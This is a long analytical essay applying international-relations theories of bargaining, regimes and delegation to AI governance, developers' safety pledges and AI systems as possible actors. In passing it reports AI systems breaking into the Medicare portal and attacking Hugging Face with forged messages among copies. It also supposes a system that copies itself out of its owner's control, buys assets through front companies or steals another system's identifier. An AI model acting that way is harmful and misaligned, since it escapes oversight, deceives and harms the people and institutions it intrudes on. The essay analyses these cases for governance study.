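In 2017 Milan Babic, Jan Fichtner and Eelke Heemskerk compared companies' revenues with governments' revenues and found that 71 of the top 100 were companies. This comparison is fairer in one respect, since it compares organizations with each other and leaves out the rest of each country's economy. But De Grauwe and Camerman's objection still applies, because a supermarket chain has to pay most of its revenue to suppliers to have any revenue next year, while a government can collect a tax without buying anything.

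Even a perfect measure of size would be a poor guide to who wins. In the mining example, the outcome depended only on what each side would lose if they failed to agree, not on the company's total sales or the country's national product. A huge firm with one irreplaceable mine in a small country may be in a worse position than a small firm that several countries want.

### Data centres, chips and model weights

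Like a mine, an AI data centre is expensive, and its building, cooling and power lines cannot be moved. Its owner can move the chips, although this takes time and money. Suppose the data centre costs $500 million and earns $100 million a year, like the mine, and that $300 million of the cost is equipment the owner can remove. The owner could earn 15 percent on that equipment elsewhere, so it needs to keep $45 million a year to stay. The host can therefore take at most $55 million a year, compared with almost $100 million from the mine.

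In general, the host's limit is *E* − *rM*, where *E* is what the investment earns in a year, *r* is the rate of return the owner could get elsewhere, and *M* is the value of what the owner could take away. Before construction, *M* is the full 500, so the limit is 25. Once the mine is finished, *M* is zero and the limit rises to *E*. The bargain obsolesces to the extent that *M* falls.

The chips also lose value as they age. If their value halves in a few years, *M* drops to 150 and the owner requires only 22.5 for them. But by then the owner will be considering new chips, and because it has not yet spent that money, the host has to offer good terms again or be left with an ageing data centre. Chile faced the same choice in 1955, but a data centre's owner will present its host with this choice far more often than a copper company did.

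All this depends on the host letting the equipment leave. Canada did not stop the oil rigs from leaving, but a government ready to seize a building would presumably also stop the owner from taking the chips out of the country. *M* would then be zero, however portable the chips are, and the owner's protection would have to come from a treaty, the backing of its home government, or the host's need for the next generation of chips.

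Model weights fit the formula badly because the developer can copy them. If a host seizes a data centre containing the weights, the developer still has the original and can keep using it everywhere else, whereas a copper company that lost its mine had no copy to use. The host therefore can't hold the weights hostage. Seizing them may still be worthwhile as theft, since the host gains a working model and the developer loses its exclusive hold on it.

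Governments that want data centres on their own soil are partly seeking the kind of control Chile had over its mines. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) quotes a French government commission which warned that weak control of the technology amounts to one-way dependence on other countries. It also cites India's determination to have "our own sovereign AI", and notes that the American chip designer Nvidia promotes the same goal and considers its own chips essential to it. A country that follows Nvidia's advice gains authority over the data centre but still depends on the supplier of the chips. Srivastava and Bullock expect states and technology companies to both cooperate and fight for control, and do not expect the companies to replace states.

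### Washington, Brussels and Canberra

The United States has the most bargaining power over the leading American developers, because their staff, their headquarters and much of their computing power are there, but it has asked them for little. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

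Reis argues that states often have reason to rely on powerful companies instead of constraining them, because the companies add to national power. This applies Stopford and Strange's argument to AI, and it seems to explain the mild accord better than the view that the developers outbargained the government, which assumes the government wanted more. Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, also welcomed the idea of a reporting duty in Australia, so industry resistance can hardly be the whole explanation.

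Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its leverage comes from controlling access to a market of some 450 million people. If a developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, a single fine of 3 percent of turnover would equal 15 percent of its European sales for a year. The developer would usually lose more by leaving the market.

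Developers can still refuse to enter a market. Meta announced in 2024 that it would keep a forthcoming model out of the EU because it found the rules there unpredictable. But an earlier dispute suggests that developers prefer to settle. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, with new privacy notices and a way for users to object to the use of their data. It had no large investment in Italy that the government could seize, but it wanted the customers and the changes cost it little.

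The latest case, Australia's dispute with OpenAI over the Medicare breach, resembles the Italian case more than the Chilean one. The government got an apology and a senior witness before it had any law requiring the company to report. Bargaining will be harder when it tries to legislate in 2027. If the new regulator fines a company with little property in Australia, collecting the fine will depend on the company wanting to keep selling there.

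That wish may matter less over time. A government can exclude a developer with little disruption while few people use its models. Once hospitals, banks and ministries depend on them, exclusion hurts the country too, and the developer can withhold the next version. Mexico's government was in that position with the carmakers. If AI follows the same course, governments have more bargaining power now than they will later, unless they ensure that hospitals and ministries can switch between developers.

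### A party with nothing invested

The bargaining so far has been with developers, not with the AI systems themselves. If Australia fined OpenAI or seized a data centre, the software that broke into the Medicare portal would lose nothing, because it owned nothing. It had invested no money and required no return, so *r* and *M* have no values for it. A government could threaten to have the system switched off, but the threat would work only if the system changed its conduct in response. If it did so because its developer had trained it to, the government would in effect still be bargaining with the developer.

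A system that had copied itself out of its owner's control might have something to lose, such as money or rented computers that it needed to finish a task. A government could offer or deny it those, so the two could bargain if the system could be relied on to keep its agreements and was still recognizably the same party a month later. The bargain would not obsolesce, because a system that can leave for another country in an afternoon keeps the bargaining power that a mining company has only before it starts to dig.

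Vernon's model requires an investor with valuable assets it cannot move, and it doesn't matter much whether that investor is a person. If an AI system with no owner used a front company to buy a power station and build a data centre beside it, the host government would have the same kind of leverage over the system that Chile had over Anaconda.

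## Regimes: explaining cooperation by rules

Vernon's model explains how a government and a firm divide the earnings of a mine, but it is less useful for dealings that follow standing rules, such as the tariffs that dozens of countries charge on one another's goods. In the 1970s scholars began to ask which rules governments followed in areas like trade, money or fishing, and why they followed them when no authority could force them to. They called such a set of rules a regime. John Ruggie introduced the term to the study of international politics in 1975, and in 1982 the journal *International Organization* published a special issue on regimes, as it had on transnational relations in 1971.

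The question of how rules explain cooperation pushed non-state actors into the background. Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, found that early work had paid attention to them, but that later work had gone back to treating states as unified, rational actors. A rule can also apply to something that has no say in it, as when governments regulate the hunting of whales. It therefore matters whether AI systems would be parties to a regime or only its subject.

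### The four parts of a regime

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner 1982) defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, on which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, about causes and about what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements or prohibitions, and decision-making procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out collective choices.

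The trade regime built on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, had all four elements. Its members believed in the principle that freer trade would make them richer, and accepted a norm that each should treat all the others' goods alike. The rules included ceilings on particular tariffs, and the procedures included rounds of negotiation in which members lowered those ceilings together.

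Krasner calls it a change within the regime when governments alter the rules or procedures but keep the principles and norms. If they abandon the principles or norms, the regime itself has changed or disappeared. A regime weakens when its parts are no longer consistent with each other or when governments increasingly act against it. For example, spies who pose as diplomats weaken the regime that protects envoys, but their secrecy suggests that nobody disputes the norm. Iran challenged the regime itself in 1979, when its government openly backed the people who had seized American diplomats.

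It can be hard to tell a change within a regime from a change of regime. In the 1970s rich countries began to charge lower tariffs on goods from poor countries, contrary to the norm of equal treatment. Their negotiators described this as a temporary exception, and so as a change within the regime. Spokesmen for poor countries argued that redistribution should replace equal treatment, which would have made the same tariffs a change of regime. Krasner accepted that observing behaviour alone could not settle such a disagreement.

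Strange (1982), in *Cave! hic dragones*, complained that the concept of a regime was imprecise, and the literature on oil gives her some support. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, referred to a postwar oil regime, although he noted that governments had never formally set one up. Haggard and Simmons replied that oil between 1945 and 1970 was a market run by a few large companies, under the producing countries' national laws and with occasional American intervention. During the Suez crisis of 1956 the United States used oil to put pressure on Britain and France, so the three governments' expectations had hardly converged. Haggard and Simmons saw advantages in counting only explicit agreements among states as regimes. This narrower definition makes a regime easier to identify, though it leaves out unwritten customs that governments follow.

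### Whether rules make a difference

Scholars who agreed that a regime existed still disagreed about whether it changed what states did. Krasner distinguished three positions. The conventional structural view, which he attributed to Strange and Waltz, holds that power and interests explain behaviour directly and regimes add little or nothing. Most contributors to the 1982 issue held a modified structural view, in which regimes matter when governments acting separately would all end up worse off. The Grotian view, named after the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, holds that any lasting pattern of behaviour produces norms, even in colonial rule or great-power rivalry.

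The Grotian view is the hardest to test because it treats every regularity as a sign of a regime, so no regular behaviour could show that a regime is missing. The other two views can be tested against each other when power shifts. Strange wrote that a change in bargaining power or perceived national interest "only too easily upset" such arrangements. Krasner answered in *Regimes and the limits of realism* (1982), the issue's closing article, that rules may change later than the power behind them and may affect who has power afterwards. A regime that outlived its founder's dominance would therefore count against Strange's view.

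### How rules help governments that distrust each other

Keohane's book tried to show that such survival was possible without assuming idealistic governments. He accepted the realist premise that states rationally pursue their own interests. He also distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government's policy happens to suit the others, so none has to adjust. Cooperation requires at least one government to act differently than it otherwise would, so it occurs only where there is actual or potential conflict.

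Keohane adapted his explanation from economics. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that the two would settle on the cheaper solution whichever of them the law favored. If the factory had a right to pollute, the laundry would pay it something between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop.

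Coase's argument depends on clear legal liability, full information and costless bargaining. Governments dealing with one another have none of these, so they miss many deals that would benefit both sides. Keohane argued that governments create regimes to provide some of what is missing.

Regimes make bargaining easier because members settle general rules once and then apply them to many cases. A standing organization gives negotiators somewhere to meet and a staff to prepare the work. Grouping issues together lets a government concede on one and gain on another. Regimes also discourage bargains that break their rules. A government that discriminated against one country's goods broke a GATT rule, which entitled the injured country to retaliate.

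Keohane considered information the most important benefit of regimes. He compared governments to people buying used cars, who offer less for every car because they cannot tell which ones are faulty. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and both sides lose. A government cannot be sure that its partner will keep a promise, so it may turn down a deal that would have worked. A regime sets standards by which governments can judge one another's records, and it may have a secretariat that gives all members the same information. Keohane added that governments that leak secrets have an advantage in making agreements, because others can see how committed they are.

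Shared standards also make a government's reputation matter more. Breaking a rule may benefit a government on the issue at hand and still be a mistake if other governments become less willing to make agreements with it on other issues. This was Keohane's main explanation of why selfish governments obey inconvenient rules.

He also argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, since members already have the information and contacts that founders lack. The trade regime had largely survived the relative decline of the United States, which had led its creation. When he wrote, the volume of industrial countries' exports had fallen only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. But Strange doubted that the United States had declined much, because the dollar still dominated world finance. If she was right that the United States kept most of its structural power, the survival of its rules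 is weak evidence that regimes have an independent effect.

Keohane did not claim that regimes are good for everyone. A cartel of oil producers can be a regime, and its purpose is to make outsiders pay more. Powerful states can also leave weaker ones with few alternatives before negotiations start. During and just after the Second World War, the United States limited Britain's financial reserves and strengthened its control over Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to refuse American plans for the world economy.

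### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

A simple game called the prisoner's dilemma shows how much of this depends on the future. Suppose two governments have promised each other not to subsidize exports. Each year, both get 3 points if they keep the promise (*R*, for reward) and 1 point if both break it (*P*, for punishment). If only one breaks it, that government gets 5 points (*T*, for temptation) and the other gets none. If the game lasts only one year, each government does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, so both break it and get 1 point instead of 3.

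Now suppose the game continues, and a point next year is worth only a fraction *d* of a point today. This discount factor falls if a government is impatient or thinks the relationship may end. Suppose also that after one breach the injured side never cooperates again. Keeping the promise is then worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total, while breaking it brings *T* once and *P* from then on. Cooperation holds if

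*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At *d* = 0.6, keeping the promise is worth 7.5 points and breaking it is worth 6.5. At *d* = 0.4, breaking it is worth more, about 5.7 points against 5. The payoffs in Keohane's own example (4, 3, 2 and 1) also give a threshold of 0.5.

Keohane drew on the work of Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who had invited people to submit computer programs for tournaments of this game. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Because it forgives, a partner can exploit it every other round, so with the payoffs above it sustains cooperation only if *d* is at least 0.67.

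All this assumes that a government knows who broke the promise. The condition can be extended to cases where it may not. The extension is neither Keohane's nor Axelrod's, but it uses the same payoffs. Suppose the injured side recognizes a defector after each round only with probability *p*, and the defector exploits it until then. Cooperation holds if

*p* ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − *d*)/(*d*(*R* − *P*)).

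At *d* = 0.6, *p* must be at least 0.67. At *d* = 0.9, a *p* of about 0.11 is enough, because a defector has a great deal to lose even if it escapes notice for several years. If *d* is below 0.5, even *p* = 1 is not enough. Inspections and shared records help a regime work by raising *p*, and an expectation of many future dealings helps by raising *d*.

### What the game leaves out

The realist John Mearsheimer attacked this reasoning in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994). He argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. He wrote that Keohane's theory dealt with states' fear of being cheated, but that states also worry about relative gains. A government may turn down a deal that makes it richer if its rival would gain more and could later use the difference against it.

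The game can include this worry if each government subtracts a fraction *k* of its rival's points from its own. The threshold for *d* then becomes (2 + 3*k*)/(4 + *k*), which is 0.5 when *k* is 0 and about 0.78 when *k* is 0.5. When *k* is 1, each side cares only about being ahead and cooperation is impossible. Krasner had already conceded in 1982 that regimes are irrelevant to such contests, so the disagreement is mostly about how often governments see each other this way.

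Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in "The Promise of Institutionalist Theory" (1995) that relative gains matter a great deal in some conditions and little in others. They argued that where relative gains do matter, an institution can help by showing each side how much the other is getting. They also asked why governments would spend so much on institutions that did nothing. Mearsheimer's partial answer was that powerful states use institutions as tools. That would explain why the founders pay for them, but it accounts less well for powerful states sometimes accepting rulings against themselves.

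The evidence that rules change behaviour is mixed. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that governments may comply with most treaties because most require little beyond what governments would have done anyway. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which formally promised the International Monetary Fund to keep payments for trade free of restrictions usually kept that promise. Jana von Stein reanalysed the question in 2005 and attributed much of the difference between signatories and other countries to which countries chose to sign. If she is right, others could use the promise mainly to identify reliable countries. That still fits Keohane's point about information but gives less support to the claim that rules change behaviour.

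Strange's remaining objections concerned what scholars of regimes chose to study. She thought the concept favoured order over change or justice, and that it directed attention to matters on which officials had already made rules, which left out the large areas with no regime. She wanted scholars to follow the bargains among governments, markets and firms that decide who gets what. A later article, *Cave 'Cave! Hic dragones'*, argues that she exaggerated how far the concept committed its users to a static view of the world centred on states. Krasner's definition refers to "actors", a word that can include firms.

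### When firms make the rules

Virginia Haufler argued in 1993 that firms could form regimes with little or no help from governments. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, for example, nuclear operators around the world founded an association whose members inspect one another's plants. Private regimes have principles, norms, rules and procedures like any other. Keohane's mechanism should apply to them too, since firms, like states, need information about whether their partners keep promises.

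Some private regimes work much better than others. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a code that the American chemical industry adopted after a leak at a factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. They found in 2000 that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other firms. The code had no outside inspections or clear penalties at the time. American nuclear operators did better with a body they set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It inspects plants and presents their grades in front of the other companies' chief executives. The operators' shared insurer requires membership, and a government regulator can close a plant. In the game, the inspections raise *p*, while the insurer and the regulator make punishment likely.

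Firms also gain influence where several sets of rules overlap. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004 for a group of overlapping institutions, none of which ranks above the others. A firm or government that dislikes the rules in one institution can try another. In the 1980s, American companies that wanted stronger patent protection were frustrated with the UN agency for intellectual property. They pressed to move the subject into trade negotiations, where their government could threaten to restrict other countries' exports. Susan Sell's *Private Power, Public Law* (2003) traces the resulting treaty largely to a committee of twelve chief executives. Only governments signed the treaty, and its text does not show the companies' role.

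### States making rules about AI

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules on AI as a regime complex with no central body like the World Trade Organization. It cites a count by the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organization, of AI initiatives launched between 2015 and 2021, 166 by international organizations and 154 by national authorities. The count shows that governments were interested, but a declaration of principles and a binding law each count as one initiative.

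Companies are prominent in these talks, but they do not have equal standing with states. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that states still have the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiations and how commitments are carried out. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all*, 2026), but only the council's member states can vote.

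In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue among governments, with its first session set for Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The panel's job is close to the one Keohane thought most useful, giving all members the same information. But the panel depends on what developers disclose, and the United States, which has the most authority over the leading developers, voted against appointing it.

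The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that China's statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments have agreed on a procedure for talking, and perhaps on a principle that incidents can endanger both of them. They have not announced a rule that either could break, so by Krasner's definition this is at most the beginning of a regime.

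An incident channel could still be useful. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese ministry by accident, Beijing would need to know whether anyone had ordered it. A prompt report would not prove that nobody had, but over several incidents Beijing could compare Washington's reports with its own investigators' findings. Limits on how powerful AI systems may become would be much harder to agree on. Each government sees AI partly as a source of advantage over the other, so *k* is probably high, and training a model is harder to observe from outside than building a missile silo.

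The parties to rules about AI are states, so none of these difficulties comes from AI systems being unusual actors. States have lasting identities and plenty to lose, and they can punish each other through trade or by withdrawing from talks. Regime theory therefore applies to rules about AI much as it does to rules about whaling, as long as each state can control the developers on its territory. A state that cannot control them makes what Keohane called an irresponsible promise, one it may fail to keep even if it wants to.

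### Developers' promises to one another

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

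The developers' position resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Each might accept a slower pace if its rivals slowed too, but would lose customers and influence by slowing alone. Anthropic acted on this logic in February, when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

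Evaluators inside the companies would help with recognition. A rival cannot see how fast OpenAI is training its next model, but an evaluator there might, and could report a breach if OpenAI had agreed to that beforehand. How much evaluators help would depend on what they are allowed to see and report. OpenAI controlled what the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could see, and evaluators working under the same terms would raise *p* only a little.

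The small number of leading developers also helps, because each can watch the others and respond. But a pledge has to include every company that could take advantage of it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had delayed a model for its own reasons, so its rivals can't count on it to delay the next one. Chinese developers are outside the pledges too. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking American antitrust law, so coordination on pace probably needs government permission.

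The discount factor may be a bigger problem. A mining company expects to deal with the same governments for decades, but a developer that believes its next model could put it permanently ahead is close to playing a last round. It may value what comes afterwards at less than half of what it can win now. With the payoffs used earlier, even perfect monitoring would not keep such a developer to its promise. The developers most convinced that AI will soon transform the world may have the weakest selfish reason to honour an agreement about it, although they may also be the most afraid of what happens if nobody honours one.

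AI developers can be parties to a regime, since they are lasting organizations with reputations and property. But the pledges of September 2026 fall short of a regime because they contain few rules and no agreed penalty, only a norm that companies should let outsiders check their work. They are closer to the early Responsible Care program than to the nuclear operators' inspections.

### AI systems as parties

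In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had language models play ten rounds of various two-player games. GPT-4 did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, but if its partner defected once, it never cooperated again. It did worse in a game where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, because it failed to take turns.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against strategies such as tit for tat. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round, which changes *d*. At a 75 percent chance of ending, *d* is 0.25 and a selfish player should defect. Google's Gemini mostly defected, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation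 after a partner had exploited it. The models' written reasoning often referred to how long the match might last, and the researchers found that this reasoning affected the models' choices.

A reputation for keeping one's word does not always make models more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the models announced their intentions and then chose their actions. When both sides had shown that they meant what they said, conflicts escalated faster. This is a single simulation with invented stakes, but it illustrates how such a reputation makes threats believable as well as promises.

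These experiments show that models can follow the logic of reciprocity, but the researchers supplied the conditions that regimes depend on. They labelled each model's partner and provided a record of its past moves, and any punishment appeared in the score. The results therefore cannot establish that a regime among AI systems would work outside the laboratory, where someone would have to provide these conditions.

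A reputation has to belong to a particular actor. The copy that broke into the Medicare portal may have stopped running when its task ended, in which case it had no next round and *d* was close to zero. The reputation could instead belong to the model, since its copies probably behave similarly, but the same model can act differently under different instructions, and developers often retrain or replace models. Another government dealing with "GPT" a year later might be relying on the record of different software.

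Recognizing AI systems is also difficult. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but could not tell whose it was, and some of the messages among the copies were forged. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy an identifier that others could check, linked to information such as who operates it and any incidents it has been involved in. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) suggests extending existing website login methods so that a system could prove which person had authorized it and for what. Both proposals would help websites deal with honest visitors. An intruding system will not present its identifier, although websites could refuse any visitor without one.

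Even a reliable identifier fails if a defector can easily get another. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001) that where people can change names freely, a community has to distrust every newcomer, including the honest ones. The earlier arithmetic extends to this case. If others always notice a breach but the defector can return under a new name, cooperation holds only if taking the new name reduces the defector's payoff by at least (*T* − *R*)/*d*, or about 2.2 points when *d* is 0.9. A developer can start thousands of copies of an AI system in the minutes a person needs to open a second account, so this penalty would have to apply to each identifier. An identifier tied to the developer's legal name would be harder to shed, but the reputation would then belong to the developer.

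Punishment raises a similar problem. In the experiments, punishment meant losing points, which the model was trying to gain. In ordinary use, switching off one copy of a model is a weak penalty because another copy can finish the task. Blocking every copy from a website or a payment account would be a stronger penalty if the system needed that access for its work.

Copies of one program might be able to cooperate without relying on reputation. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that if two programs can read each other's code, each can be written to cooperate only with a program identical to itself. Neither can then gain by defecting, even in a single round. Today's AI models do not offer this certainty. Two copies can verify that they have the same weights, but they would also have to compare their instructions, and nobody can yet tell from a model's weights how it will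 behave.

Keohane's mechanism therefore fails for most current AI systems because of one assumption, that whoever breaks a promise today will still be there to bear the consequences. The mechanism could work for a system if its developer or a government gave it a permanent identifier and something to lose, such as a deposit that it needed for its work and would forfeit if it broke a promise. A system outside anyone's control would have to accept this arrangement voluntarily. It might do so if websites and banks otherwise refused to deal with it, but it could also try to borrow or steal the identifier of a system they already trusted.

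## Delegation: how international organizations gained autonomy

Keohane valued international organizations mainly for the information they give governments. Other scholars studied how the staff of these organizations use the authority that governments give them. Waltz doubted that they could do much with it. In *Theory of International Politics* he wrote that an international organization either acquires some of the capabilities of a state, as the medieval papacy did, or soon proves unable to do anything important without the support, or at least the acquiescence, of the main states concerned. Mearsheimer's view that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power implies the same.

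The term "acquiescence" allows international organizations more autonomy than Waltz seems to have intended. A government may let a decision it dislikes stand because reversing it would take too much trouble, or it may not know about the decision at all. In either case, the organization's staff have done something that its member states did not choose.

### Granting authority and keeping control

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets an agent act on a principal's behalf. The principal must be able both to grant the authority and to take it back. The US Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but that does not make it his principal, because it did not give him his office. If Congress authorizes him to write environmental regulations and can later withdraw that authority, it is his principal for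 that task. Donors and newspapers may influence officials a great deal without being their principals.

Governments delegate because an organization can do things that are hard for them to do separately. One weapons inspectorate can build expertise that dozens of foreign ministries would otherwise each have to develop. Two governments in a trade dispute may accept a panel's ruling when neither would let the other decide. Hawkins and colleagues expected less delegation where governments wanted different things, or where an organization's voting rules did not match the distribution of power among its members.

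An agent may then do something its principal does not want, which is called agency slack. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish shirking, in which the agent makes too little effort, from slippage, in which it moves policy towards its own preferences. They also distinguish discretion, the freedom a principal deliberately gives, from autonomy, the freedom that remains once the principal's controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results.

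Principals can screen candidates before they appoint them, monitor what they do and punish slack. They can monitor through regular inspection or, more cheaply, by waiting for outsiders the agent has harmed to complain. Suppose an agent gains *G* from slack and loses *L* if the principal notices, which happens with probability *q*. A self-interested agent will slack if *G* > *qL*. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, the principal has to notice at least a quarter of the time to deter slack. A principal that can double the loss needs to notice only half as often. Since inspection costs money, principals often do better to tolerate some slack than to eliminate it.

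Most international organizations have many members, which makes control harder. For example, three governments might want a development bank to spend 20, 50 and 80 percent of its money on environmental projects, respectively. If they can change the bank's instructions only by unanimous vote, the staff can choose any share between 20 and 80, because at least one government would veto any change. If two votes are enough and voting is easy, the staff have to stay at 50, since two of the three will always prefer 50 to any other figure. The staff's freedom in this example comes entirely from the members' disagreement and their voting rule, so it would disappear if all three wanted 50.

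A sanction can also hurt people other than those whose behaviour a member wants to change. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, voted to admit Palestine. American law barred funding for any UN body that admitted Palestine, so the agency lost 22 percent of its budget. The other governments knew before they voted that American funding would stop, but most of the loss fell on the agency and its programmes.

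Governments do not always give less freedom to staff who disagree with them, although the theory predicts that they would. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) finds that officials of existing organizations regularly help states design new ones, and that they gain discretion over the design even when they openly oppose what the states want. The paper's subtitle suggests that states grant this discretion because it "sweetens the pot" for officials whose help they need.

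### The World Bank and the environment

Scholars could use the World Bank to study whether governments can regain control of an international organization. In the early 1980s the bank lent Brazil more than $400 million for a scheme that included a paved highway into the Amazonian state of Rondônia. Settlers followed the road and cleared large areas of forest. American environmental groups took the matter to Congress, which had to approve money for the bank. A 1989 law barred the American director on the bank's board from supporting projects likely to do serious environmental harm unless an assessment had been available 120 days before the vote. In 1993 the bank set up an Inspection Panel to receive complaints from people harmed by its projects.

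Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, compared several institutional reforms at the World Bank with its lending from 1980 to 2000. In their model, voters delegate to governments, governments to the bank's directors, and the directors to its management and staff. At each step, those given authority can depart from what those above them wanted. The model also allows for disagreement among the bank's members. Nielson and Tierney expected governments to regain control by changing how the bank selected staff, monitored projects and approved loans. They found that lending moved towards environmental projects after the members had agreed on such reforms, while earlier complaints had achieved much less.

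This sequence suggests that the bank's strongest members had some control over it, but not complete control, because its lending took years to follow their preferences. But in the same period, governments around the world created environment ministries and borrowers began to ask for environmental loans themselves, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the shift the reforms caused.

Gutner (2005), in *World Bank Environmental Reform*, agreed that principal-agent theory was the most promising approach to international organizations. According to Nielson and Tierney's (2005) reply, *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*, she doubted that their model was new and criticized their methods and data. In a companion article, she argued more generally that governments often give an organization conflicting tasks. A bank told both to lend quickly for growth and to protect forests will fail at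 one of these tasks however obedient its staff are, and an outsider could easily mistake that failure for slack.

Loans are also an incomplete measure of what a bank does, since much depends on the borrowers and partners who carry out the projects. *The World Bank, Bureaucratic Rationality and Partnerships for the Environment* (2020) examines the partners to which the bank gave discretion over managing biodiversity programmes. It argues that these partners used their discretion for their own purposes instead of providing global public goods. A reform at headquarters may therefore change what the bank approves but have little effect where the projects are carried out.

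### Authority from rules and expertise

To use the principal-agent account, scholars need to know what an agent wants, which is hard to determine for an organization that states created and whose mission they wrote. Barnett and Finnemore raised this objection in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), before the account became standard. Many NATO officials, for example, had opposed its recent expansion, even though it should have given them the larger budgets and additional responsibilities that economists often assume bureaucracies want. Hawkins and colleagues replied in effect that their approach assumes nothing about preferences and leaves each scholar to specify them. The approach is therefore compatible with almost any organization, but it does not explain what the staff want.

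Barnett and Finnemore based their answer on the work of Max Weber, the German sociologist of bureaucracy. People accept an official's decision because it follows general rules and because the official knows more than they do. Rules and expertise also make a bureaucracy look neutral, which adds to its power. The World Bank had far more influence over development policy than its share of aid would suggest, because governments trusted its economists. Officials can also classify people. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, may give someone it classifies as a refugee protection that it does not offer to an economic migrant in the same camp.

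The same rules and expertise can lead an organization to defeat its stated purpose. Barnett and Finnemore described five ways this happens.

| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrationality of rationalization | Staff fit the mission to the procedures they already have | The UN holds elections in divided countries even when its own officials think them premature |
| Bureaucratic universalism | Staff apply one general rule to very different places | The IMF prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates in the Asian financial crisis, much as it had in Latin America |
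| Normalization of deviance | Small exceptions add up until staff take them for the rule | UNHCR gradually relaxed its conditions for sending refugees home |
| Insulation | Staff share a training and get little feedback on their results | World Bank reports described a Lesotho that historians and geographers would hardly have recognized |
| Cultural contestation | Departments with different values pull policy in different directions | UN officials in Bosnia tried to protect civilians and stay neutral between the armies |

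The refugee case shows that this process can be gradual. Until about 1980, UNHCR regarded returning home as one of three lasting solutions, along with settlement in the country of refuge or in a third country. A return had to be safe and voluntary, because refugee law forbids sending people back to danger. Over the next two decades, in its manuals and resolutions, the agency began to weigh that principle against other goals, such as supporting a peace agreement. Each exception was small, and officials who joined later might not have recognized it as an exception.

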